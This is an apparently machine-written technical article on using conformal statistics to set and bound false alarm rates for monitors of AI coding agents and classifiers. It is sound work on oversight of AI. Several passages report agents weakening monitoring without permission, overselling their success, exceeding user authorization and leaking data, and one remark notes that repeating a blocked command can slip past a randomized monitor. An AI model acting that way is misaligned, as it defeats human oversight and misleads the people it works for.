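# Finite-sample guarantees on false alarm rates for runtime AI behavior monitors

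## Monitors, thresholds and the meaning of a false alarm guarantee

A runtime monitor is software that reads a running AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and can raise an alarm. Developers use monitors because training and pre-release testing cannot cover every situation that a deployed system will meet. An alarm may cut off a reply, block a command or send a transcript to a human reviewer. Some monitors are language models prompted to judge what another model does. Others are small classifiers that read text or, in the case of probes, a network's internal activations. They all work in much the same way at the last step, when the monitor produces a number and raises an alarm if it passes a cutoff.

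A monitor keeps interrupting harmless work if its cutoff is too low and lets misbehavior through if the cutoff is too high. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that rank new cases against old ones. They choose the cutoff from a limited number of harmless examples and provide a mathematical bound on how often harmless activity will set off an alarm.

### A monitor calibrated on 99 runs

Suppose a company's employees give programming tasks to a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. A run is everything the agent does for one request. A monitor follows the run and gives it one score between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. The company's engineers pick past runs at random, read them closely, discard any in which the agent misbehaved, and stop when they have 99 benign ones. A run is benign if it contains none of the behavior the monitor is meant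 to catch, so a run in which the agent wrote bad code can still be benign.

These 99 runs are the calibration set. The engineers score them and sort the scores. The five highest (invented for this example) are 0.91, 0.84, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.72. Statisticians call the value at a given rank in a sorted sample an order statistic, so 0.91 is the largest order statistic of the 99 scores and 0.79 is the third largest. The engineers then pick a threshold, and the monitor will raise an alarm on every later run that scores above it.

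A monitor's false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm on a benign run, and its detection rate is the probability that it raises one on a run with the targeted misbehavior. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot increase either. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) notes that false alarms interrupt users unnecessarily, while missed detections create a false sense of security.

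How low a false alarm rate has to be depends on what an alarm does and how often the monitor makes a decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop reading them carefully. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead whether the riskier actions may go ahead. On 10,000 real tool calls (actions such as shell commands) by Anthropic employees, the full system had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Its quick first stage would have blocked 8.5% of the calls on its own, so a second stage rechecks the calls it flags. Anthropic considers 0.4% tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. If every false alarm ended the session, the same rate would be a serious problem in long tasks.

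*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of false alarm control for language model classifiers, gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day. A false alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to human analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750. An operator therefore needs to estimate the rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, often from far fewer than 10,000 examples.

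### Why the calibration set holds only benign runs

The false alarm rate depends only on benign runs, so engineers can estimate it without examples of misbehavior. They would need such examples to set a threshold for a chosen detection rate, and real ones are hard to get. Anthropic collected only 52 real cases of Claude Code going beyond what its user authorized, because each required the agent to try something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

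OpenAI ran into the same scarcity. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that decides whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. The monitor's approval rate on real traffic was 99.1%, but that traffic held too few dangerous actions to test detection, so the researchers used synthetic cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that another OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised no real alerts at the highest severity. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it.

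Milder misbehavior is more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real transcripts, found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset, and of agents overselling their success in 1.8%. A monitor that is good at catching one of these behaviors may be poor at catching the other. Anthropic's system, for example, missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of the 52 real oversteps. An engineer with only the synthetic cases would have expected about a third as many misses on the real ones.

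Benign runs are plentiful by comparison, though someone still has to confirm that they are benign. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) notes that the standard theory assumes a clean calibration set, and examines what happens without one. At a rate of 1.9%, a batch of 99 unread runs would contain about two with severe monitor evasion. If those two have high scores, they can raise the threshold, which reduces both false alarms and detections. If the monitor missed the evasion and gave them low scores, the engineers have 97 benign scores instead of the 99 they assume, so the false alarm rate is slightly higher than they believe.

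Selection bias is probably a bigger problem in practice. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-legitimate emails are not a random sample of legitimate email, because they enter the calibration set through particular routes, such as an analyst's review or a customer's confirmation. In the coding example, engineers who kept only the runs they could check quickly would calibrate on short, simple runs, and longer runs might score higher even when nothing is wrong.

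The engineers must also keep the 99 runs out of the monitor's training data. A classifier tends to give lower scores to benign examples it was trained on than to new ones, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low. Bista and colleagues therefore prescribe training the scorer, validating it, freezing it, and only then calibrating on separate benign data. Any later change to the scorer requires calibrating again.

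### Why an observed rate is no guarantee

Suppose the engineers had only 20 benign runs and set the threshold at the highest score. None of the 20 exceeds it, so the observed false alarm rate is zero. Yet a new benign run will exceed it with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If the new run is no different in kind from the 20 old ones, and no two of the 21 scores are equal, each score is equally likely to be the highest. The new run triggers a false alarm exactly when its score is the highest, which has probability 1/21. Ties can only reduce this probability, because the monitor raises no alarm when a score equals the threshold. This proof doesn't depend on how the monitor computes its scores or on the shape of their distribution.

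Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) state the general rule behind this in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Among *n* such scores, any particular one is at most the *k*-th smallest with probability at least *k*/*n*. With *n* = 21 and *k* = 20, the new score stays at or below the threshold with probability at least 20/21. For the company with 99 runs and a threshold of 0.91, the same reasoning gives a false alarm probability of at most 1/100.

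The observed zero is misleading because the engineers used the same 20 scores both to set the threshold and to count the alarms. The problem is worst when there are few examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measured it in a citation checker for AI-written research summaries. The guarantee there was about detection, with a target of catching at least 90% of faulty citations, but the arithmetic is the same. With 25 calibration examples, a threshold read directly off the examples caught 85%, while the conformal rule, which corrects for sample size, caught 92%. The gap had closed by about 200 examples.

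Thresholds tuned by eye or by search can still go wrong with more data. Bista and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate emails for phishing and tuned a threshold for 1% false alarms on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. On the test emails, the false alarm rate was 4%. A conformal threshold, set on 2,000 separate legitimate emails, gave 0.8%. Sampling error on 1,705 emails is only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to explain the miss. A likelier cause is that the model used only 11 distinct scores, so moving the threshold by one step changes the result for many emails at once. With a different classifier, whose scores took 1,176 values, the tuned threshold gave 0.8%. Tuning often works, but it doesn't give the operator a bound on the false alarm rate.

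### Exchangeability and independence

The proof assumed that the new run is "no different in kind" from the old ones. The exact condition is that the scores are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. In the example, someone who saw the 21 scores in a shuffled list could not tell which one came from the new run.

Two scores are independent if learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. Independent scores from the same distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable scores need not be independent, as the example of an urn shows.

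Suppose an urn holds 21 tickets, each with a different score, and they are drawn one by one without replacement. The ticket with the highest score comes first with probability 1/21 and second with probability 20/21 × 1/20, which is also 1/21. The same holds for every later position. All orders of the tickets are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each draw changes what remains in the urn. Before the drawing starts, the probability that the last ticket has the highest score is 1/21, but if the first 20 draws have not produced the highest score, the last ticket is certain to have it.

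This is useful because operators often sample without replacement. If the company draws 99 calibration runs and one test run at random from a fixed archive of benign runs, the 100 scores are exchangeable, regardless of how the runs in the archive are related. But the 1/21 is an average over all the sets of 20 runs that the engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with a much higher false alarm rate. A high-confidence guarantee, which limits how often such a set is drawn, needs more than exchangeability. Gao (2026) states this explicitly in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of monitors that read agents' activations, and requires independent calibration examples for such a guarantee.

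Exchangeability is also easy to lose. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the example of data collected over time, where the order carries information. If the company calibrates in spring and gives its agent a new underlying model in summer, the summer runs may score higher throughout, and the spring bound no longer applies to them. The same can happen if all 99 runs come from one team and the next request comes from another. The unit used for calibration must also match the unit in which operators count false alarms. As Gao stresses, operators deal with false alarms per task or per run, while researchers often test monitors on single rows of a dataset. A threshold calibrated on single commands bounds the false alarm rate per command, and a run can contain hundreds of commands.

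### What the bound covers

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee distribution-free. If the benign runs are exchangeable and the scorer was fixed in advance, the probability that a new benign run raises an alarm is at most the chosen level, whatever the scoring method or the distribution of scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. An operator can therefore use it with a neural network whose inner workings are not understood.

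For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't show how well the monitor detects misbehavior. If the company's monitor ignored the agent and gave each run a random score between 0 and 1, a threshold at the highest of 99 benign scores would give a false alarm rate of 1/100, as the theory requires, but the detection rate would also be 1/100. A monitor that gave misbehaving runs lower scores than benign ones would detect even fewer of them and still satisfy the bound.

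Real monitors do better than chance, but they too trade some detection for fewer false alarms. When Anthropic's second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, the share of real oversteps that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on about nine misses among 52 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The false alarm rate, measured on 10,000 calls, is much more precise.

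Bista and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover detection, workload or fairness between subgroups. The bound applies to the average over all benign runs, so some kinds of run can have a much higher false alarm rate. If one benign run in a hundred is a database migration, and the monitor raises an alarm on every migration and on no other benign runs, the overall false alarm rate is 1%, but the people who run migrations get a false alarm every time. The bound also does not determine what share of alarms are false, since that also depends on how common misbehavior is.

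## Setting a threshold by rank: inductive conformal anomaly detection

With 99 benign runs, setting the threshold at the highest score keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%. If the company can tolerate 5%, it can lower the threshold to catch more misbehavior. Inductive conformal anomaly detection is the standard way to work out how much lower the threshold can go. Statisticians usually describe the method in terms of p-values, but it only requires counting scores.

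### The procedure

The engineers first build the scorer, using any data except the calibration runs, and freeze it. Then they score the *n* benign calibration runs and choose a level α, the highest false alarm rate they will accept. When a new run comes in, the monitor scores it and computes its conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1)

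The monitor raises an alarm if *p* is at most α. In the company's example, the five highest of the 99 calibration scores were 0.91, 0.84, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.72. With α = 0.05, the rule works out like this:

| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | *p* | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.73 | 4 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.72 | 5 | 0.06 | No |

The cutoff is 0.72, the fifth largest calibration score. In general, let *k* be α(*n* + 1) rounded down to a whole number. The rule then raises an alarm exactly when the new score is above the *k*-th largest calibration score. If it is above, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, so *p* is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than α. Otherwise, at least *k* of them are, so *p* is at least (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is more than α. The engineers can therefore compute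 the threshold once and store a single number.

The p-value is still useful if different alarms lead to different actions. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if *p* is above 0.10, send it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, escalate it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and block it at 0.005 or below. One calibration set bounds the false alarm rate at every tier, so at most 10% of legitimate emails are sent to an analyst, escalated or blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked. A *p* of 0.03 means that 3% of the runs, counting the new one, scored at least as high as the new one, not that the new run has a 3% chance of being benign.

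### Why the false alarm rate is at most α

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself, so *p* is the fraction of all *n* + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new one. If no scores are tied, *p* is the new score's rank from the top divided by *n* + 1. For a benign run exchangeable with the calibration runs, each rank from 1 to *n* + 1 is equally likely. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) presents this uniform distribution of ranks as the idea behind all conformal methods. The monitor raises a false alarm when the rank is *k* or less, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1), or exactly 5% with 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05.

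Even when scores tie, the false alarm rate is at most *k*/(*n* + 1). A score counts as extreme if at most *k* of the *n* + 1 scores, itself included, are at least as high, and the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the new score is extreme. Every extreme score is at least as high as the lowest extreme score, and at most *k* scores are that high, so at most *k* scores are extreme. The new run is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that its score is extreme is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and ties can make it lower.

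Without ties, the false alarm rate is only slightly below the bound. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the matching result for prediction, where the error rate is at most 1/(*n* + 1) below the chosen level. The gap comes from rounding *k* down. With 50 examples and α = 0.05, *k* is 2.55 rounded down to 2, so the false alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. With 59 examples, it would be exactly 5%.

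Leaving out the two 1s in the formula makes the p-value too small. A run that scored higher than all the calibration runs would have a p-value of 0, and the monitor would raise an alarm even at a level of one in a million.

With the 1s in place, *p* can never be below 1/(*n* + 1), so the monitor cannot raise an alarm if *n* is less than 1/α − 1. It needs at least 19 benign examples for a 5% level, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. This failure is easy to overlook, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and so satisfies the bound. Some versions of the method raise an alarm only if *p* is strictly below α. With 99 examples and a 5% level, that moves the threshold up to the fourth largest score, and with 19 examples the monitor can never raise an alarm.

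### From prediction to ships, cars and language model agents

Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer presented the underlying theory as a method of prediction in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) illustrate it with 19 numbers, ranging from 10 to 22, from an experiment by Emanuel Czuber's students in 1900. To test whether a value is plausible for the twentieth number, they add it to the other 19 and measure how far each of the 20 lies from their average. They rule the value out if it lies farthest away, which happens to the true value at most one time in 20. This gives a 95% prediction interval of 10 to 23, and the twentieth number was 16. R. A. Fisher's classical formula gives the same range but assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution.

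Anomaly detection applies the same test to a value that has already arrived and raises an alarm if the test rules it out. The original procedure compares every example with all the others for each check, so a neural network used for scoring might have to be retrained every time. The inductive, or split, version trains once and calibrates on separate data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* credits this version to Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002).

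Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed conformal anomaly detection for ship surveillance. According to the thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, only a few analysts monitor the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically in the Baltic Sea. In *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011), Laxhammar and Falkman proposed a detector that compares each route with its nearest neighbors among earlier ones. A year later, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, they scored each route by its most unusual stretch, because a short odd maneuver can disappear in the average over a long voyage. They suggested that analysts check only the routes that raise an alarm and that all other routes join the reference data. This saves work, but an anomaly that the detector misses then counts as normal. Their inductive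 detector followed in 2015. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* reports that the detector's alarm rate matched the chosen level in tests on real vessel tracks.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied the method to machines partly controlled by neural networks. One test case was an emergency braking system in a driving simulator, where a network estimated the distance to the car ahead from camera images. The network was trained on images with little or no rain, and in heavier rain its errors could cause a collision. Cai and Koutsoukos trained two scorers on the same 8,160 images as the braking network and calibrated them on 2,040 others. In 108 simulated drives with light rain, the monitors raised at most two false alarms, depending on the settings. In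 92 drives with heavier rain, they raised an alarm in every one, after about a second or less on average.

The conformal bound does not cover those results. Cai and Koutsoukos expected a monitor that reacted to single p-values to raise too many false alarms, so they combined several p-values into one statistic and searched for settings that gave a short delay. Their false alarm rate is therefore an estimate from test drives, and even zero false alarms in 108 drives is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Their p-value also omits the 1s that the standard formula adds to the numerator and denominator, which makes little difference with 2,040 calibration images but would matter with 20.

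Researchers have since applied the method to language model agents. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, used it on single steps of a Llama 2 agent that did household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations. They estimated how promising each step was by simulating how the task might continue, and used conformal p-values to label steps as successful or failing. They then used the labels to train probes on the model's internal activations. *GridAnchor* (2026) computes conformal p-values for the claims that language model agents send each other while running an electricity grid, and calibrates separately for each class of claim. Gao also mentions CORA, which calibrates when an agent that operates a graphical interface may act and when it must hold back.

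### A poor score lowers detection

The scores for ships and cars measured how unusual something was. A score for an AI agent can instead measure how closely a run resembles known misbehavior. The bound on the false alarm rate holds for both, as it does for any score fixed in advance. Shafer and Vovk explain that when conformal methods are used for prediction, a bad measure makes the predictions too vague to be useful.

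A bad measure can raise a monitor's threshold so much that it misses misbehavior. Suppose the scorer gives harmless database migrations scores around 0.97. If five of the 99 calibration runs are migrations, the threshold, which is the fifth largest score, is about 0.97. The false alarm rate is still at most 5%, but the monitor lets through a misbehaving run that scores 0.90. A better scorer would have given the migrations low scores, and the threshold might have been 0.72. Laxhammar and Falkman warn that a poorly chosen measure can miss subtle but important anomalies.

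Only the order of the scores matters. As Shafer and Vovk note, squaring every (positive) score changes nothing, nor does any other transformation that preserves their order. Engineers can therefore improve a conformal monitor only by changing which runs score higher than others, not by rescaling its output.

### Tuning the score on the calibration set

The engineers have to keep the calibration runs out of training because a classifier tends to give benign runs it was trained on lower scores than new ones. In the extreme case, it memorizes the 99 runs and gives each a score of 0 and every other run a positive score. The threshold is then 0, so every new run raises an alarm, benign or not.

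Real classifiers memorize less, but calibrating them on their training data still measurably raises the error rate. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026) examines language model agents that people control through brain–computer interfaces. A classifier uses the brain signal to confirm each command, and the error to control is a false confirmation. With a target error rate of 5%, calibration on separate data gave a rate of 5.3% (95% confidence interval 3.9% to 7.0%). The rate was 9.1% (7.3% to 11.3%) when the calibration data had also been used for training.

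Adjusting one or two settings does much less harm than training a whole network. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the extra error "tuning bias" and finds that it depends on the complexity of what is tuned and the size of the calibration set. *SpeedCP* (2025), a faster method for computing prediction ranges, chooses two parameters on the calibration data. Its error rates were close to those of a version that used half the data for tuning and half for calibration.

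Choosing between finished scorers is also a form of tuning. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) points out that picking the predictor that does best on the calibration data voids the guarantee, and develops corrections. If engineers try ten monitor prompts, calibrate each at a 1% false alarm rate on the same runs and keep their favorite, the chosen monitor can raise a false alarm only when at least one of the ten would. Its false alarm rate is therefore at most 10%. The true rate is probably much closer to 1%, because the ten monitors would tend to raise alarms on the same runs, but 1% is no longer guaranteed. The simplest remedy, used in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026), is to make all such choices on a separate tuning set and use the calibration set only for the final threshold.

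### Tied scores

Language models asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, so many benign examples share a score and the threshold cannot separate them. In Bista and colleagues' tests, none of the 11 scores that Claude Sonnet 4 gave lay between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose that three of the company's 99 benign runs score 0.9, six score 0.7 and the other 90 score 0.3 or less. At a 5% level, the threshold is the fifth largest score, which is 0.7. The monitor raises an alarm only on higher scores, so it misses every misbehaving run that scores 0.7. Its false alarm rate is about 3%. The company would accept 5%, but lowering the threshold would also flag the benign runs that score 0.7 and raise the rate to about 9%.

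Counting only the calibration scores strictly higher than the new one is a mistake. A run that scores 0.7 would then have a *p* of 0.04 instead of 0.10, and the monitor would raise alarms on about 9% of benign runs at a nominal 5% level. If all scores were equal, it would raise an alarm on every run.

Random tie-breaking can make use of the missing 2%. Let *A* be the number of calibration scores higher than the new one, *E* the number equal to it, and *U* a random number between 0 and 1. The randomized p-value is

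*p* = (*A* + *U*(*E* + 1)) / (*n* + 1)

For a run that scores 0.7, *A* is 3 and *E* is 6, so *p* is uniformly distributed between 0.03 and 0.10. The monitor raises an alarm on two out of seven such runs, and the overall false alarm rate is exactly 5%.

It is exact because, given the 100 scores, *p* is uniform between 0 and 1 for a benign new run. If equal scores are grouped together, the run belongs to a group of *b* scores with probability *b*/100, and its p-value is then spread evenly over an interval of length *b*/100. The groups' intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping. Laxhammar and Falkman's 2012 detector already broke ties this way, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) does too.

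An engineer who has saved only the ordinary p-values might spread each one over the gap between it and the next lower value possible with that calibration set. This ignores whether the new score equals a calibration score or lies just below it. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) gives a case with three calibration examples in which the result is at most 0.75 with probability 76.3%, above the 75% that the guarantee allows. The excess is small, but a correct calculation only requires saving *A* and *E* as well.

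Randomization also lets a monitor raise alarms when it would otherwise have too few examples to do so. With 50 examples and a 1% level, a run that scores above all of them triggers an alarm with probability 51%, and no other run triggers one. The false alarm rate is exactly 1% if there are no ties, but even a perfect scorer would miss 49% of misbehavior. Deng and Fu simulated a less extreme case, with a 5% level and 50 benign scores drawn from a bell curve. The cases to be detected scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. Randomization raised the detection rate from 37.1% to 41.9%, compared with 44.1% for a tester who knew the exact distribution of benign scores. With 500 examples, randomization made almost no difference. Deng and Fu conclude that randomization does not generally replace a larger calibration set. Another response to small samples is to use the same examples for both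 training and calibration, as the methods in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) do.

### What coarse scores cost in practice

*ConformalGuard*, by Bista and colleagues, shows how much tied scores can matter with real language models. They compared three classifiers. They trained one, the small language model BERT, on 26,202 emails, and simply asked the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. They set the conformal threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% level, which puts it at the twentieth largest score. The test set held 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

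They also set thresholds in three other ways, using a separate validation set. One tuned a threshold on the raw scores for 1% false alarms. Another first applied temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident the scores are by dividing their log-odds by a fitted constant. The third used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the value of a fitted step function that never decreases.

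| Classifier | Distinct scores | Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | Raw threshold | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | 1,176 | Temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | 1,176 | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | 1,176 | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | All three alternatives | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
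| GPT-4o | 10 | All three alternatives | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference for Claude and GPT-4o. Neither method can reorder the scores or separate emails with the same score, and there were so few distinct scores that the threshold ended up in the same place.

The conformal method met the 1% target for all three classifiers, but the loss in detection varied widely. It was negligible for BERT. With Claude, the share of malicious emails that got through doubled, from 6.2% to 12.5%. GPT-4o missed almost half of the malicious emails. One of its possible thresholds gave 0.1% false alarms and the next gave 1.5%, so the conformal rule had to take the stricter one. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for use at 1%. An operator who could accept 1.5% false alarms would be better off setting a higher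 target. At 5%, the conformal rule picked the threshold with 1.5% false alarms and 88.7% detection. Raising the target from 1% to 5% did not change Claude's results.

Averaging several answers can produce finer scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o again with some randomness in its answers. A single answer per email gave 33 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold detected only 28.5% of malicious emails, fewer than before. Averaging three answers gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%. The false alarm rate was 0.5% in both cases. More distinct scores don't help if they are mostly noise. Averaging three answers also triples the number of model calls, and engineers have to settle on the averaging procedure before they calibrate.

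Random tie-breaking raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 56.4% to 80.0%, with 1.1% false alarms on the test emails, which is within sampling error of the 1% target. Claude's detection rate rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%, and BERT's did not change. But 17.2% of the decisions with GPT-4o depended on the random number, and two runs disagreed on 7% of emails. Bista and colleagues kept the deterministic rule so that the same email would always get the same treatment. Random decisions have another drawback in a monitor that blocks an agent's actions. If the monitor draws a new number for each attempt, an agent that repeats a blocked command may succeed the second time.

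The detection rates may not carry over to real inboxes. The emails came from several public collections, and a simple text classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, so the models may have relied partly on differences between the collections instead of signs of phishing. Spam made up 71% of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues estimate that if 2% of emails were malicious, the conformal threshold would reduce BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. However, BERT's tuned threshold had also met the 1% target and was only slightly less strict.

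They also repeated BERT's calibration with random subsets of the 2,000 legitimate emails. With only 100 emails, the false alarm rate still averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so the rate could easily exceed the 1% target with an unlucky subset.

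## How far one calibration set can be trusted: order-statistic bounds and sample sizes

With 99 benign runs and a threshold at the fifth largest score, the company's 5% bound holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have picked. They picked one, and the monitor will apply the threshold from that set to every later run until someone recalibrates.

Reehorst and Schniter make this point in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), a study of detectors for unfamiliar images. They use a high-confidence guarantee, which holds for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets but requires more examples and a higher threshold.

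### How much the false alarm rate varies

Suppose that the benign runs are independent and that no two scores are ever equal. For each run, let *u* be the probability that a new benign run would score higher. A run with *u* = 0.03 is at the edge of the top 3% of benign runs. Since 3% of runs are in the top 3%, 10% are in the top 10%, and so on, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

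A threshold's false alarm rate is the *u* of the run that set it. The *r*-th largest score belongs to the run with the *r*-th smallest *u*, so the false alarm rate behaves like the *r*-th smallest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. For that number to lie close to *x*, *r* − 1 of the others must fall below *x* and the remaining *n* − *r* above it. The probability density is therefore

*f*(*x*) = *n*! / ((*r* − 1)! (*n* − *r*)!) × *x*^(*r* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *r*)

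This is the Beta(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) distribution. Its mean is *r*/(*n* + 1), which is the average guarantee, and its variance is *r*(*n* − *r* + 1) / ((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)).

For the company, *n* is 99 and *r* is 5. Across calibration sets, the false alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. It is above 9% for one set in 20 and below 2% for another one in 20. Over the next 1,000 benign runs, the company might expect 50 false alarms, but with a set from the unluckiest 5% it should expect more than 90.

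There is a simple way to compute such probabilities. The rate exceeds *x* exactly when at most *r* − 1 of the calibration runs come from the top *x* of all benign runs. The number of runs from that top group follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, so

P(rate > *x*) = P(Bin(*n*, *x*) ≤ *r* − 1)

The company's false alarm rate exceeds 5% if four or fewer of its 99 runs come from the top 5%, which happens in about 45% of draws.

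More calibration data reduces how far the false alarm rate exceeds its target, but doesn't make exceeding it less common. With 999 runs and a threshold at the 50th largest score, the rate's standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points, and only one calibration set in 20 gives a rate above 6.2%. The rate still exceeds the 5% target in about 48% of calibration sets, because the average guarantee centers it on that target.

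In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points from the class that should not trigger an alarm. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with an observed false alarm rate of at most 5%. The true rate was above 5% for about half of these thresholds. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did not help.

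Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, found a similar spread with real emails. He split a spam dataset at random eight times and each time built a conformal predictor with a nominal error rate of 5%. Test error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, partly because the training data also changed with each split.

### The high-confidence rule

To get a high-confidence guarantee, the operator chooses two numbers. One is α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and the other is δ, the acceptable probability of drawing a calibration set that breaks the bound. The threshold is the *r*-th largest score, where *r* is the largest rank that satisfies

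P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *r* − 1) ≤ δ

Equivalently, the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) must be at most α. If even *r* = 1 fails this condition, the operator certifies no threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the probability on the left is 0.6% for the largest score, 3.9% for the second largest and 12% for the third. At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the company has to use the second largest score, which raises its threshold from 0.72 to 0.84. It can then be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 4.7%. Reehorst and Schniter get the same result by lowering the cutoff for the conformal p-value. The company's monitor would raise an alarm at *p* ≤ 0.02 instead of *p* ≤ 0.05.

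The rank depends only on *n*, α and δ, so the engineers can fix it before they see any scores. Gao notes that ties can only make the bound more conservative, as with the average guarantee.

The rule also gives the minimum number of examples. The highest possible threshold is the largest calibration score, and its false alarm rate exceeds α when none of the *n* runs comes from the top α. The probability of that is (1 − α)^*n*. Setting it to at most δ gives

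*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Highest false alarm rate | Average guarantee | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the minimum is about 3/α examples, three times as many as the average guarantee needs. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more examples, whereas cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

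An operator with only the minimum number of calibration runs gets a very strict threshold. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the false alarm rate averages 1.7% although the company would accept 5%. The monitor therefore misses some misbehavior that it could have caught at 5%. The average rate rises to 3.9% with 999 runs and about 4.6% with 9,999. In the phishing study by Bista and colleagues, which used 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% target, a high-confidence threshold would have been the 13th largest score instead of the 20th.

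Gao applied the rule to four tests of activation monitors, calibrating each on independent benign cases. At a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the threshold was the largest of 69 scores in the first test, the 12th largest of 372 in the second and the second largest of 100 in the third. The average rule would have allowed the third, 18th and fifth largest. The fourth test had 23 cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao certified no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention because a false alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success.

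The confidence level applies to a single calibration. If the company recalibrates every month on new runs, each calibration has up to a 5% chance of breaking the bound, and the chance that at least one does over a year is up to 46%. Dividing δ by 12 keeps the yearly chance below 5%, but raises the minimum number of runs needed each month for a 5% false alarm rate from 59 to 107.

### Tolerance limits and Neyman-Pearson classification

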